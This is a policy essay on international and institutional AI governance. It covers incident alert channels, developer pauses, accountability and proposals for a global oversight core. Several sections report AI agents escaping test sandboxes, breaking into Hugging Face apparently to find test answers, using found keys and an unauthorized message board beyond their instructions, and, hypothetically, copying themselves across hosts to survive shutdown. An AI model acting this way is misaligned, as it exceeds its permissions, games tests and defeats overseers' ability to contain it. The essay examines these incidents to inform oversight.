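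The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, have only just begun to set up a way to warn each other. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). The offer did not include chip export controls. Five days later the White House announced that the countries had agreed on a channel for AI incidents, and Beijing confirmed it the next day (ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). That is very fast for diplomacy, but a channel speeds up only the warning, and only if the government with the problem chooses to use it. The signatories of the Paris Declaration also promised to share warnings, but neither the United States nor China signed it.

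### Pauses by the companies

OpenAI's September pause is the best example so far of a developer stopping itself. During a training run on 20 September, an agent that was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network's filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). The company admitted that it had assumed in its safety case that this could not happen. The pause ended on 1 October. It was OpenAI's second pause in three months (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026), and the company expects to need more. The first followed the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that a forthcoming model might have reached the company's "Critical" threshold for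 hacking ability (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*).

TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that OpenAI's kill switch failed in September. By November the company had a central system that can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online (日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026)). The automatic stop may matter more than the 35-second halt, because nobody has to reach an executive and debate whether to interrupt an expensive run.

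The 35 seconds do not include the time it takes to detect a problem. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents went beyond their instructions while collecting information from federal websites. They used developer keys they had found to get Education Department data, which turned out to be public. In another case, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. OpenAI did not disclose until late September that it was reviewing these incidents. If a company takes 30 days to notice a problem, cutting the time to halt a job from an hour to 35 seconds shortens the whole response by about 0.1%.

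Anthropic slowed down without an emergency. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. The company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That fairly describes the commercial cost, but the effect on safety may be much smaller. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

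### Who can stop a system?

Governments can also stop a model. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July, according to an October analysis in the legal publication Lawfare. The department did not need a new statute or an agreement with another country. The order worked because Anthropic had kept the models' weights to itself and so could cut off every customer at once.

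When one company controls a model, that company and its home government can stop it quickly. Other governments have much less power. The European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a general-purpose model from the EU market, but it cannot halt a training run in California. The Netherlands and Taiwan could hold back the machines and chips a developer needs next year, but that would not affect the ones it already has.

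If a developer is unwilling to stop, its home government would have to force it to. The US government has shown that it can act, but President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China. The Chinese government has similar reasons to let its companies continue. If both the developer and its government wanted to continue, no institution could make them stop.

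Decentralization helps more when a developer is unaware that something is wrong. Outsiders can sometimes see what the people responsible have missed or kept quiet, as Sweden did in 1986 and Transluce did with OpenAI's agents. Transluce also reported an unsuccessful attempt to hack an Education Department website, which OpenAI has not confirmed. But outsiders can't see misbehavior that stays entirely within a developer's own computers. In that case, the embedded evaluators would probably be the only independent people with a chance of noticing.

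Nobody could be sure of stopping an AI system that had copied itself onto rented machines in 20 countries. Each hosting company could shut down its own machines, and each government could order the companies in its country to do so, but the system might survive if a single host were slow. The coalition that fought the Conficker worm had a few weeks to prepare, and the worm followed a fixed schedule, but a capable AI system might change its plans when the first hosts acted. If the model were open-weight, somebody could start another copy even after a successful shutdown.

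### Waiting for a crisis

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress toward global AI governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the consequences of inaction are too great to ignore.

The response to Chernobyl supports this view. Five months after the accident, governments adopted a convention that requires states to notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them, and it entered into force a month later. Governments could draw on guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published in 1985, which states had largely ignored, and the convention needed only three countries' consent to take effect. The accident made governments willing to act, and the earlier work allowed them to do so before that willingness faded. This is a good reason to draft AI agreements now, even if no government is ready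 to sign them.

The convention adopted after Chernobyl is a poor reason to wait for an AI disaster before negotiating. It applied only to later accidents and did nothing for the people near Chernobyl. An AI disaster might also leave nobody in a position to negotiate, or set governments blaming each other.

Lifland would rather create the time in advance by pausing AI research as soon as possible, then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. Amodei considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If American companies paused alone, they could therefore keep their lead through a negotiation as quick as the one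 after Chernobyl, but not through one as slow as Kyoto.

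## Who answers when overlapping bodies fail?

When many institutions could have stopped an AI disaster and none did, people will want to know which to blame. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined accountability in 2007 as a relationship in which an actor must explain its conduct to a forum that can ask questions, pass judgment and impose consequences. A developer that publishes a safety report has explained itself, but it is accountable in this sense only if someone can question the report and penalize the developer for what it did.

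Responsibility for a danger can fail in three ways. A gap occurs when nobody is responsible. An overlap occurs when several bodies are responsible, so each may wait for the others. A mismatch occurs when the responsible body lacks the power to act, like a factory inspector who needs the owner's permission to enter.

### Many hands

When many people contribute to a failure, it can be hard to blame any of them. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 paper about government officials. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, which may punish people for decisions they knew nothing about, and blaming the whole organization, which lets the individuals in it escape blame. He proposed asking instead whether each official's acts or omissions contributed to the result, and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them.

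When information is scattered among several bodies, each can more credibly claim ignorance. Suppose a developer tests a model, an outside evaluator checks part of the work, and a regulator relies on both reports. If each had only part of the evidence that the model was dangerous, all three could truthfully say they didn't know. To hold anyone responsible, people would have to agree beforehand on who must combine the evidence.

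Bodies in a polycentric regime also have several audiences that want different things, as the legal scholar Julia Black pointed out in 2008. Some care whether a regulator keeps to its legal mandate, others whether it is fair, gets results or represents the people it affects. Pleasing one audience can alienate another. An evaluator may lose its access to developers if it publishes everything, or the public's trust if it accepts redactions. Black also observed that regulators try to shape these demands rather than simply obey them. A body with many audiences may therefore answer mainly to the ones it most needs to please.

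### Waiting for somebody else

The worry about overlap draws heavily on a 1968 psychology experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané. Students in New York each sat alone in a room and discussed college life over an intercom. The other voices were all recordings, and one of them seemed to have a seizure. The researchers varied how many people each student thought were listening.

| Listeners, including the student | Students who sought help before the seizure ended | Average delay | Chance that at least one listener would seek help |
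|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| 2 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| 5 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column uses the same formula as the unilateralist's curse, on the assumption that all the listeners were real and decided independently. Five people as reliable as the lone student would almost never all fail to help. But each person was more reluctant to help when others were listening, which canceled the benefit of having more people, so the victim would have been about as safe with one listener as with five. The samples were small, with 13 students in the first and last rows and 26 in the middle one.

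In another experiment, Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported it. If students in groups of three had acted independently, somebody would have reported it in 98% of groups, but somebody did in only three of the eight groups. The students could see one another, and probably took the others' calm as a sign that nothing was wrong.

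Real bystanders often do better. Richard Philpot and colleagues (2020) studied security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten of them, and someone was more likely to intervene when more people were present.

These findings don't carry over directly to institutions. The students had no assigned role and only a few minutes to decide, whereas an agency has a mandate and permanent staff, and may want the credit for taking charge. The smoke experiment is more worrying for regulators because they can also see how others react. If several respected agencies have raised no alarm about a model, another may conclude that none is needed.

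### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack with some of their usual safeguards switched off. Agents escaped from the isolated test environment, broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find answers to the test, and accessed five customer datasets. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

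OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the missed warnings. In late May, an internal team noticed forbidden internet access and an agent using an unauthorized message board. On 5 July, security staff responded to a related problem, but the leaders in charge did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. They fixed part of the problem and the tests resumed. Thompson's problem arose here within a single company, so a clear chain of command is not enough to prevent it.

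Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion itself. It disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI came forward five days later. Until then, nobody could hold it accountable. This is a good argument for the minimal transparency rules that Chesterman (2026) recommends in *Architecture Without an Architect* so that people can trace an AI system's actions back to a person, company or state.

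| Body | What it could require | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An end to its own tests | Resumed tests in July, began stopping them on 19 July, then published its findings |
| Safety committee of OpenAI's board | Answers from management | Received briefings and oversaw the company's review |
| Supplier of software with a flaw that the agents exploited | Nothing from OpenAI | Received OpenAI's reports of the flaws and worked with it on a fix |
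| Hugging Face | Nothing from OpenAI | Stopped the intrusion, disclosed it and hired forensic specialists |
| Law enforcement | Evidence of a crime | Received a report from Hugging Face and heard from OpenAI |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Reports of critical safety incidents | Decided that this incident fell below the threshold |
| California's attorney general | Evidence, and penalties through a court | Opened an investigation in September and sued in November |
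| California's legislature | New laws | Held a hearing on 10 August |
| EU AI Office | Information and access to models, from 2 August | Sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Federal Trade Commission | Evidence about business practices | Reportedly began a wider investigation of AI developers |
| Congress | Evidence and new laws | Members demanded records, with little effect |
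| METR and Redwood Research | Nothing without OpenAI's consent | Published a report on the agents' behavior |
| CrowdStrike | Nothing | Helped OpenAI check its account |

Before the attack, no public body in the table checked whether OpenAI's test environment was secure. California's 2025 AI law, SB 53, came closest. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. But the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had warned. The chair of the committee that held the August hearing said it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

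The law also left a gap after the attack. It mainly requires reports of incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that SB 53 is meant to generate evidence for later policy. A reporting threshold that misses a break-in by hundreds of agents is much too high for that purpose. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company has asked the state to strengthen the law. Its leaders had opposed the stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

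The EU's AI Office gained its power to demand access to models less than two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, and its evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Office later judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, but legal experts dispute whether the AI Act applies (Euronews, 2026, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*). Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that developers had to report this incident but might not have to report future ones. OpenAI filed no formal report about a separate incident, RubyGems, and the Act is unclear about how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported (Euractiv, *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

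The outside investigators had good access but a narrow assignment. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that METR and Redwood could examine only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well the company responded. They could therefore explain the agents' conduct much better than the company's.

Several public authorities investigated at once after the break-in, and there is little sign that any stood by because it expected another to act. Their main problem was that none had both the duty and the power to look beforehand.

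### California's suit

California sued on 16 November, using much older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI:

- tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight
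- ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped
- broke its own internal policies while assuring the public that it had strong safeguards
- obstructed the investigation, answering subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

The state also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

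OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. A spokesman also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and said the company was cooperating with the attorney general (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). In its August account, OpenAI said the incident should never have happened. It acknowledged that monitors it already used elsewhere were not running on these tests, and estimated that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

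The two sides also disagree about who noticed first. The state says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, while OpenAI wrote that its own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July and that it then notified Hugging Face. The suit may settle this, because a court can order the company to produce its records.

California is asking the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total at most $400,000. The total could be far larger if the court counted misleading statements to individual users, but the changes to its practices would probably matter more to a company of OpenAI's size.

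### Would one authority be more accountable?

Defenders of overlapping institutions can point out that this case came to light because there were several of them. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI did, the attorney general obtained an incident count that OpenAI had not published, and Reuters uncovered an earlier incident involving a German website. A single agency that depended on OpenAI's cooperation might have kept all of this quiet. But each discovery came after the harm, and KQED notes that other developers' silence does not prove they have had no similar incidents.

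Courts can also assign blame when no regulator had a clear duty. California's suit shows that old, general laws can cover conduct that a new AI law misses. But the suit took four months to file, and a judgment may take years. That delay is acceptable after the theft of five datasets, but a judgment after a catastrophe would come too late to protect anyone.

A world body might be even harder to hold to account. In 2010, UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti, and the epidemic killed about 10,000 people. Victims sued in New York, but American courts upheld the UN's legal immunity and dismissed the case. The UN did not acknowledge its role until 2016. A global AI agency could have similar immunity, and its victims would have no second agency to turn to. Its founders could avoid this by giving it an independent tribunal and inspector, so the problem in Haiti had more to do with how the UN was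 designed than with centralization.

### Remedies

An AI law could reduce waiting and confusion by naming one lead authority, but others would need the power to take over if it fails to act. The EU's data protection law similarly has one national regulator lead each cross-border case, usually the one where the company has its European headquarters. Ireland therefore leads many cases against American technology companies, and other regulators have often complained that it is slow or lenient. In 2023 the Irish regulator proposed no fine for Meta's transfers of data to the United States. A board of European regulators overruled it, and Meta was fined €1.2 billion.

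A developer should keep some duties even when it hires others to do the work. OpenAI's agents exploited flaws in another company's software, and a law against delegating responsibility for containment would prevent a developer from using the other company's flaws as a defense. Inside the company, a named person needs a similar duty that they cannot delegate. OpenAI has since written clearer rules about which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Under these rules, staff should pause the activity that triggered a most severe alert if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rules are sensible, but OpenAI can change them.

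Joint liability lets a victim collect the full amount from any responsible party, which can then seek contributions from the rest. The victim does not have to work out each party's share, so this directly addresses the problem of many hands. But it could drive out small evaluators, who might have to pay for all the damage from a disaster because they missed one flaw. Joint liability makes more sense for the companies that control a system than for everyone who checked it.

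OpenAI set the limits of the METR and Redwood investigation, which was the investigation's worst weakness and one that public inquiries would have addressed. METR wants companies to log incidents and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones or at least review the findings, according to The Decoder. A government could go further and copy the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents. The board can compel evidence, and because it does not regulate airlines, it can criticize the agency that does. Plaintiffs cannot use its official report in a damages suit, which gives companies less reason to hide mistakes from it.

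Whistleblowers can report problems before an accident. Most AI frameworks protect them, though New York's law does not, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. California's AI law protects certain safety staff who report a violation of that law or a substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. An employee who saw the message board in May might not have known that it was a violation or such a danger. Protection would be more useful if it also covered reasonable reports of a lost safeguard or an escaped agent, made before anyone could tell how serious the consequences would be.

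## Could a small global core support decentralized governance?

A country's law can name a lead authority and let others take over if it fails, but no legislature can do this for the whole world. Some people therefore propose a global core, in which governments would give a worldwide body a few functions and leave the rest decentralized. The European Union follows a similar principle, called subsidiarity, under which it normally acts only where its members cannot achieve a goal well enough by themselves.

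### A test for the core

The hard part is deciding what countries cannot achieve by themselves. A power to restrict what people build or release probably belongs in the core if it meets four conditions:

1. The harm crosses borders. Otherwise the country that makes a mistake pays for it, and has a reason to correct it.
2. One defector can cause the harm. If it depends on everyone's total effort, a group of willing countries can prevent much of it without the rest.
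3. Nobody can undo the harm. If people can repair the damage, countries do better to try different rules and copy the best.
4. Inspectors can check compliance. A rule that nobody can check restrains only honest countries, which then fall behind.

Greenhouse gases cross borders and do lasting damage, but a group of countries can still do a lot of good without the others. The last known stocks of smallpox virus, by contrast, meet all four conditions. Governments agreed to keep them in only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, which the World Health Organization inspects. Even this check is imperfect, since in 2014 American officials found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom near Washington.

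Checking matters so much because a penalty deters only people who expect to pay it. If *G* is the gain from breaking a rule, *d* the chance of detection and *P* the penalty, a developer that cares only about money will comply when

*d* × *P* > *G*

A penalty has to exceed $20 billion to deter a violation that would gain a company $10 billion if inspectors catch half of violators. If they catch one in 20, it has to exceed $200 billion, which few companies could pay.

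Some functions fail the test but still work best in one place. A single register of AI incidents, for example, is useful for the same reason as the internet's single root, and people would use it voluntarily.

### Five designs

| Design | What the core does | Who has to belong | What a violator faces | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel only | Assesses the evidence | Anyone willing | Nothing, since there are no rules | Researchers' time |
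| Shared evaluation standards | Agrees on tests, so that members can rely on each other's results | Countries with evaluation institutes | Others stop accepting its results | Skilled testers and computing power |
| Jurisdictional certification | Audits national AI regulators | Most large markets | Limits on trade in AI and chips | A competent regulator in every member, and some lost trade |
| Agreed red lines | Names capabilities or uses that nobody may allow | Every country able to cross them | Whatever the treaty provides | Lost benefits, and arguments over definitions |
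| Verified limits on very large training runs | Tracks chips and inspects big data centers | At least the United States and China | Loss of chip supplies, or an end to the other side's restraint | Inspectors in secret facilities, and slower progress |

Governments' reluctance to give up secrets and freedom of action is a bigger obstacle to any of these than money. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change spends roughly $10 million a year, because its scientists volunteer. The International Atomic Energy Agency's regular budget is a little over €400 million, less than the largest cloud companies together invest in a day.

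A scientific panel already exists, and it requires neither. Shared evaluation standards require a little more. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) cites a dataset of more than 1,400 AI-related standards and reports that companies don't know which to follow or whom to hire to check them. Google's philanthropic arm paid for the work. Common tests would reduce this confusion, but they would not stop a developer from releasing a model that failed one.

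Limits on training runs would restrain developers directly, and whether inspectors could enforce them depends on the size of the run. The number of chips a run needs is

chips = total operations ÷ (operations per chip per second × seconds)

Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's leading 2022 chip achieves in practice, and training takes 90 days.

| Size of training run | Chips needed |
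|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | About 32,000 |
| 10²⁵ operations | About 3,200 |
| 10²⁴ operations | About 320 |

A site with 32,000 of these chips uses tens of megawatts of electricity, so it is hard to hide. The 320 chips would fit in one room, and newer chips would take up less space.

The limit would also have to fall over time. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations would take only about 4 × 10²⁴ three years later. The core could delay the first dangerous model and perhaps the next few, but eventually dangerous training runs would be too small for inspectors to find. Verified limits can therefore gain time for other defenses but would work poorly as a permanent solution.

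### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) presents the most detailed of the five designs. (Two of the twelve authors worked for Microsoft.) The proposed International AI Organization would certify countries, and each country would regulate its own companies. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes this kind of monitoring as somewhat more intrusive than self-reporting, which the Paris Agreement uses.

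To earn a certificate, a country would have to require licenses for models trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, for the companies that train them, and for data centers with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Licensed data centers could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers. The model threshold is low enough to cover Kimi K2.5, which the FRONTIER Act's threshold would miss. But a data center with just under 1,000 of the 2022 chips would need no license, and it could train a model with 10²⁴ operations in about a month.

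Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell chips to those countries. A country might have to write these trade limits into its own law to be certified. Punishment would then be the default, whereas governments usually have to find the will to punish a violator. Trager and colleagues cite evidence that treaties work best when they link enforcement to trade and finance.

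They also warn that a key country's departure could start a cascade. Suppose complying costs a country as much as losing 40% of the world market for its AI products. Staying in is worthwhile if the other members make up 70% of that market. If a member with 35% leaves, access to the remaining 35% is no longer worth the cost, and others have a reason to leave too.

Import limits would be hard to apply to software. A customs officer can refuse a shipment of chips, but cannot tell whether engineers used an uncertified model to design a car. The plan also leaves out military and intelligence systems. National laws often exclude them too, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), though governments may regulate them through unpublished rules. A developer that moved its riskiest work into a defense program could escape both the plan and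 those laws.

Certification helps protect secrets because foreign inspectors would not need to enter a leading developer's offices. Some secrets might still matter for writing the standards. For example, the right computing threshold depends on how efficient the best training methods are. Trager and colleagues suggest that a government could recommend a standard without explaining it, but they accept that this would persuade fewer people.

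### How aviation does it

Civil aviation has used a similar arrangement for decades. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets minimum safety standards and audits how well its 193 member states oversee safety. It does not audit airlines or airports (ICAO, *Frequently Asked Questions*). The audit program began in January 1999, after widespread concern about weak national oversight (ICAO, *USOAP Background and Evolution*). By January 2025 it had reached 187 states, which oversee 99% of international air traffic, ICAO reports.

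Auditors ask standard questions in eight areas, such as pilot licensing and accident investigation. A country's score is

score = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100%

South Africa received a preliminary 95.12% in April 2026, according to the law firm Deneys. Publicity adds some pressure. AeroSafety World (2008) reported that every member had agreed by 2008 to put its results online, although a one-page chart was enough.

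ICAO cannot ground an airline, so national regulators impose the penalties. In 2015 its auditors found serious weaknesses in Thailand's oversight. Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) later barred them from starting services to the United States. Thailand created a new aviation authority and rechecked the country's airlines. ICAO withdrew its warning in 2017, but the US restriction lasted until 2025.

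Trager and colleagues point out that civil aviation accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, despite a many-thousandfold increase in passengers. Better aircraft and navigation explain much of this, and for most of the period ICAO had no regular audits. The Thai case is better evidence, because the sequence from audit to penalty to reform is fairly clear.

Such audits can miss serious problems, as the Boeing 737 MAX shows. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the plane's certification work, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. ICAO audits countries' oversight systems, not aircraft designs. After the second crash, China and the European Union grounded the plane before the United States did. The global audit was useful, but countries also needed the freedom to act on their own judgment.

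Aviation had several advantages that AI lacks. A plane has to land somewhere, and the authorities there can turn it away. An unsafe airline can kill its own passengers, so it has a strong reason to improve. Accidents are also common enough to show which rules work. Even so, regular audits began 55 years after governments agreed to create ICAO, and countries still have difficulty overseeing safety, according to ICAO's *USOAP CMA Report*. The United States is also one of the main enforcers in aviation, whereas for AI it would have to enforce rules against its own leading companies.

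### Carnegie's plan and Maas's book

Some scholars doubt that governments need a global core with authority. In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Klein and Patrick (2024) expect separate institutions to build scientific understanding, set standards, share AI's benefits and protect collective security. They argue that this lets institutions specialize, lets membership vary by task, and allows progress before anyone ratifies a treaty.

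They also expect gaps, duplication and forum shopping, and cite the governance of cyberspace as a warning. To address these problems, they propose shared principles and wider participation, including China's. These remedies are probably enough for sharing benefits or setting most standards. They are much less convincing for collective security, where a gap between two institutions could allow a catastrophe.

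Matthijs Maas's *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025) also does not propose a single blueprint. He asks which technological changes matter most to society, how AI disrupts the law and institutions meant to govern it, and how overlapping institutions affect one another. He is skeptical of banning techniques, because most also have harmless uses. Red lines have a better record, but someone has to specify the harm they are meant to prevent, so he prefers to focus on what AI systems can do.

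In his October 2026 review, Chesterman praises the book's range but complains that it uses the word "we" more than 400 times without explaining who would act. A few companies decide what to build and when to release it, and neither they nor their governments necessarily want what "we" want. He thinks the most important missing rules are red lines against AI that nobody could control or contain. (Chesterman was the principal researcher for the UN's AI advisory body.)

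He is right that a design is of little use unless someone is willing to enforce it. The certification plan, for instance, relies on the largest markets shutting out violators. But Maas's caution about definitions also matters. The term "uncontrollable AI" describes a danger well but makes a poor rule, because an inspector needs to know which test a model must pass and what happens if it fails.

### The three test cases

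Applying the four conditions to misuse, loss of control and racing gives a fairly short list of functions for the core.

| Function | Crosses borders? | One defector enough? | Irreversible? | Can inspectors check? | Who should do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting open weights for models that could help make a pathogen | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they test before release | The core sets the limit and home governments enforce it |
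| Screening DNA orders | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by placing test orders | The core sets a minimum and governments enforce it |
| Protecting power grids from hackers | Sometimes | Yes | Rarely | Yes | National governments and grid operators |
| Containing models during training and testing | Yes | Yes | Possibly | Only from inside the company | Home regulators inspect, and the core audits the regulators |
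| Limiting very large training runs | Yes | Yes | Possibly | Yes, for the largest | The core, starting with the United States and China |
| Labeling synthetic images | Partly | No | Rarely | Often | National governments and companies |

For misuse, the core would cover a few decisions that make dangerous abilities widely available. It would not watch everyone who uses AI, because that would fail the condition about checking and give the core far too much power.

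Loss of control is harder for the core to address because the evidence is mostly on a developer's own computers. Having the core audit regulators would help only if those regulators had inspectors inside the companies. The core could also keep an up-to-date list of officials in every country who can order a shutdown, which would cost little and save hours in an emergency.

Racing between countries is the strongest argument for verified limits on training, because a country gains much more from restraint if it can see that its rival is holding back too. Such limits would not end the race, because a developer could still use its chips to run more copies of an existing model or to improve its methods through smaller experiments.

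### The Call for Control

The call that Finland and Norway led in September 2026 comes close to proposing a core. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains three demands:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks.
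2. Governments and regional organizations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene countries when AI crosses capability thresholds.

The 22 original signatories represented 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among them. Support later grew to more than 30 countries.

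The proposal is more cautious than its title. The signatories demand mandatory testing from companies, although only governments can make it mandatory. They ask UN members only to "explore" an institution, and they give it no power to stop a developer. It might also be too late to convene countries after a model crosses a threshold, unless they have already agreed on what to do.

Progress since then has been mostly on testing and reporting. The Paris Declaration cites the Call, but its signatories did not repeat the proposal for a new institution. They agreed only to explore whether "a cooperation mechanism would help" with incident reports. Britain hopes for a global AI agreement from the G20, among other things, according to Stanciuc's September report.

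### Too strong or too weak?

People who distrust central power worry that a small core would grow. The Financial Action Task Force, one of the models for the certification plan, was set up in 1989 to combat money laundering. It took on terrorist financing in 2001 and later the financing of weapons proliferation, and some governments have used its standards as an excuse to restrict charities. The founders of an AI body could require every member's consent for a new function but let staff adjust technical details such as the computing threshold. This would slow the body's growth but also make it harder to respond to a danger the founders had not foreseen.

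The leading AI powers might also capture the core. The International Atomic Energy Agency's board reserves seats for the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, and Trager and colleagues consider a similar rule for AI. They would balance those seats with representatives of other countries, technical experts and civil society. No balance would be perfect, because the United States and China may refuse to join a body they cannot influence, and other countries may not trust one that they control.

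A core could also become a single point of failure, because every country might share its mistakes. A minimum standard that countries can exceed, like the Basel rules in Canada, reduces this danger only if some countries do exceed it. Being able to exceed the standard also doesn't help when the mistake is a prohibition, such as a red line that blocks research on a defense, so prohibitions need more evidence and regular review.

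From the other side, in *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) answered the Call on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk. He wants immediate limits on recursive self-improvement, in which companies use AI to build better AI. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, his colleague Aguirre (2026) welcomed leaders' calls for pacing and coordination but wanted practical solutions quickly. They make a good case for urgency, but self-improvement happens inside a company, so a limit on it would be much harder to verify than a limit on large training runs.

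The most serious weakness is the absence of the United States and China. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes a federal, polycentric system for AI, but the proposal is designed for liberal democracies and leaves authoritarian countries to a separate inquiry. A global core cannot limit the AI race without China.

Trager and colleagues suggest starting with a smaller group of countries and expanding it. Even without the United States and China, such a group could agree on tests, train inspectors and draft emergency rules, so that the two countries would have a working system to join. It could also set conditions for selling AI in its own markets. But it could not verify the largest American and Chinese training runs, and trying to force either country to cooperate might provoke retaliation. For verifying those runs, an agreement between the two countries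 would be more useful than a treaty among all the others.

Until the United States and China agree to join, a weak core might make people complacent. Governments could point to it when voters asked who was preventing a disaster, much as managers of the space shuttle *Challenger* relied on a backup seal. The core could reduce this danger by publishing a list of the developers it could not examine. If both countries stayed out, the list would probably include every company developing frontier AI.
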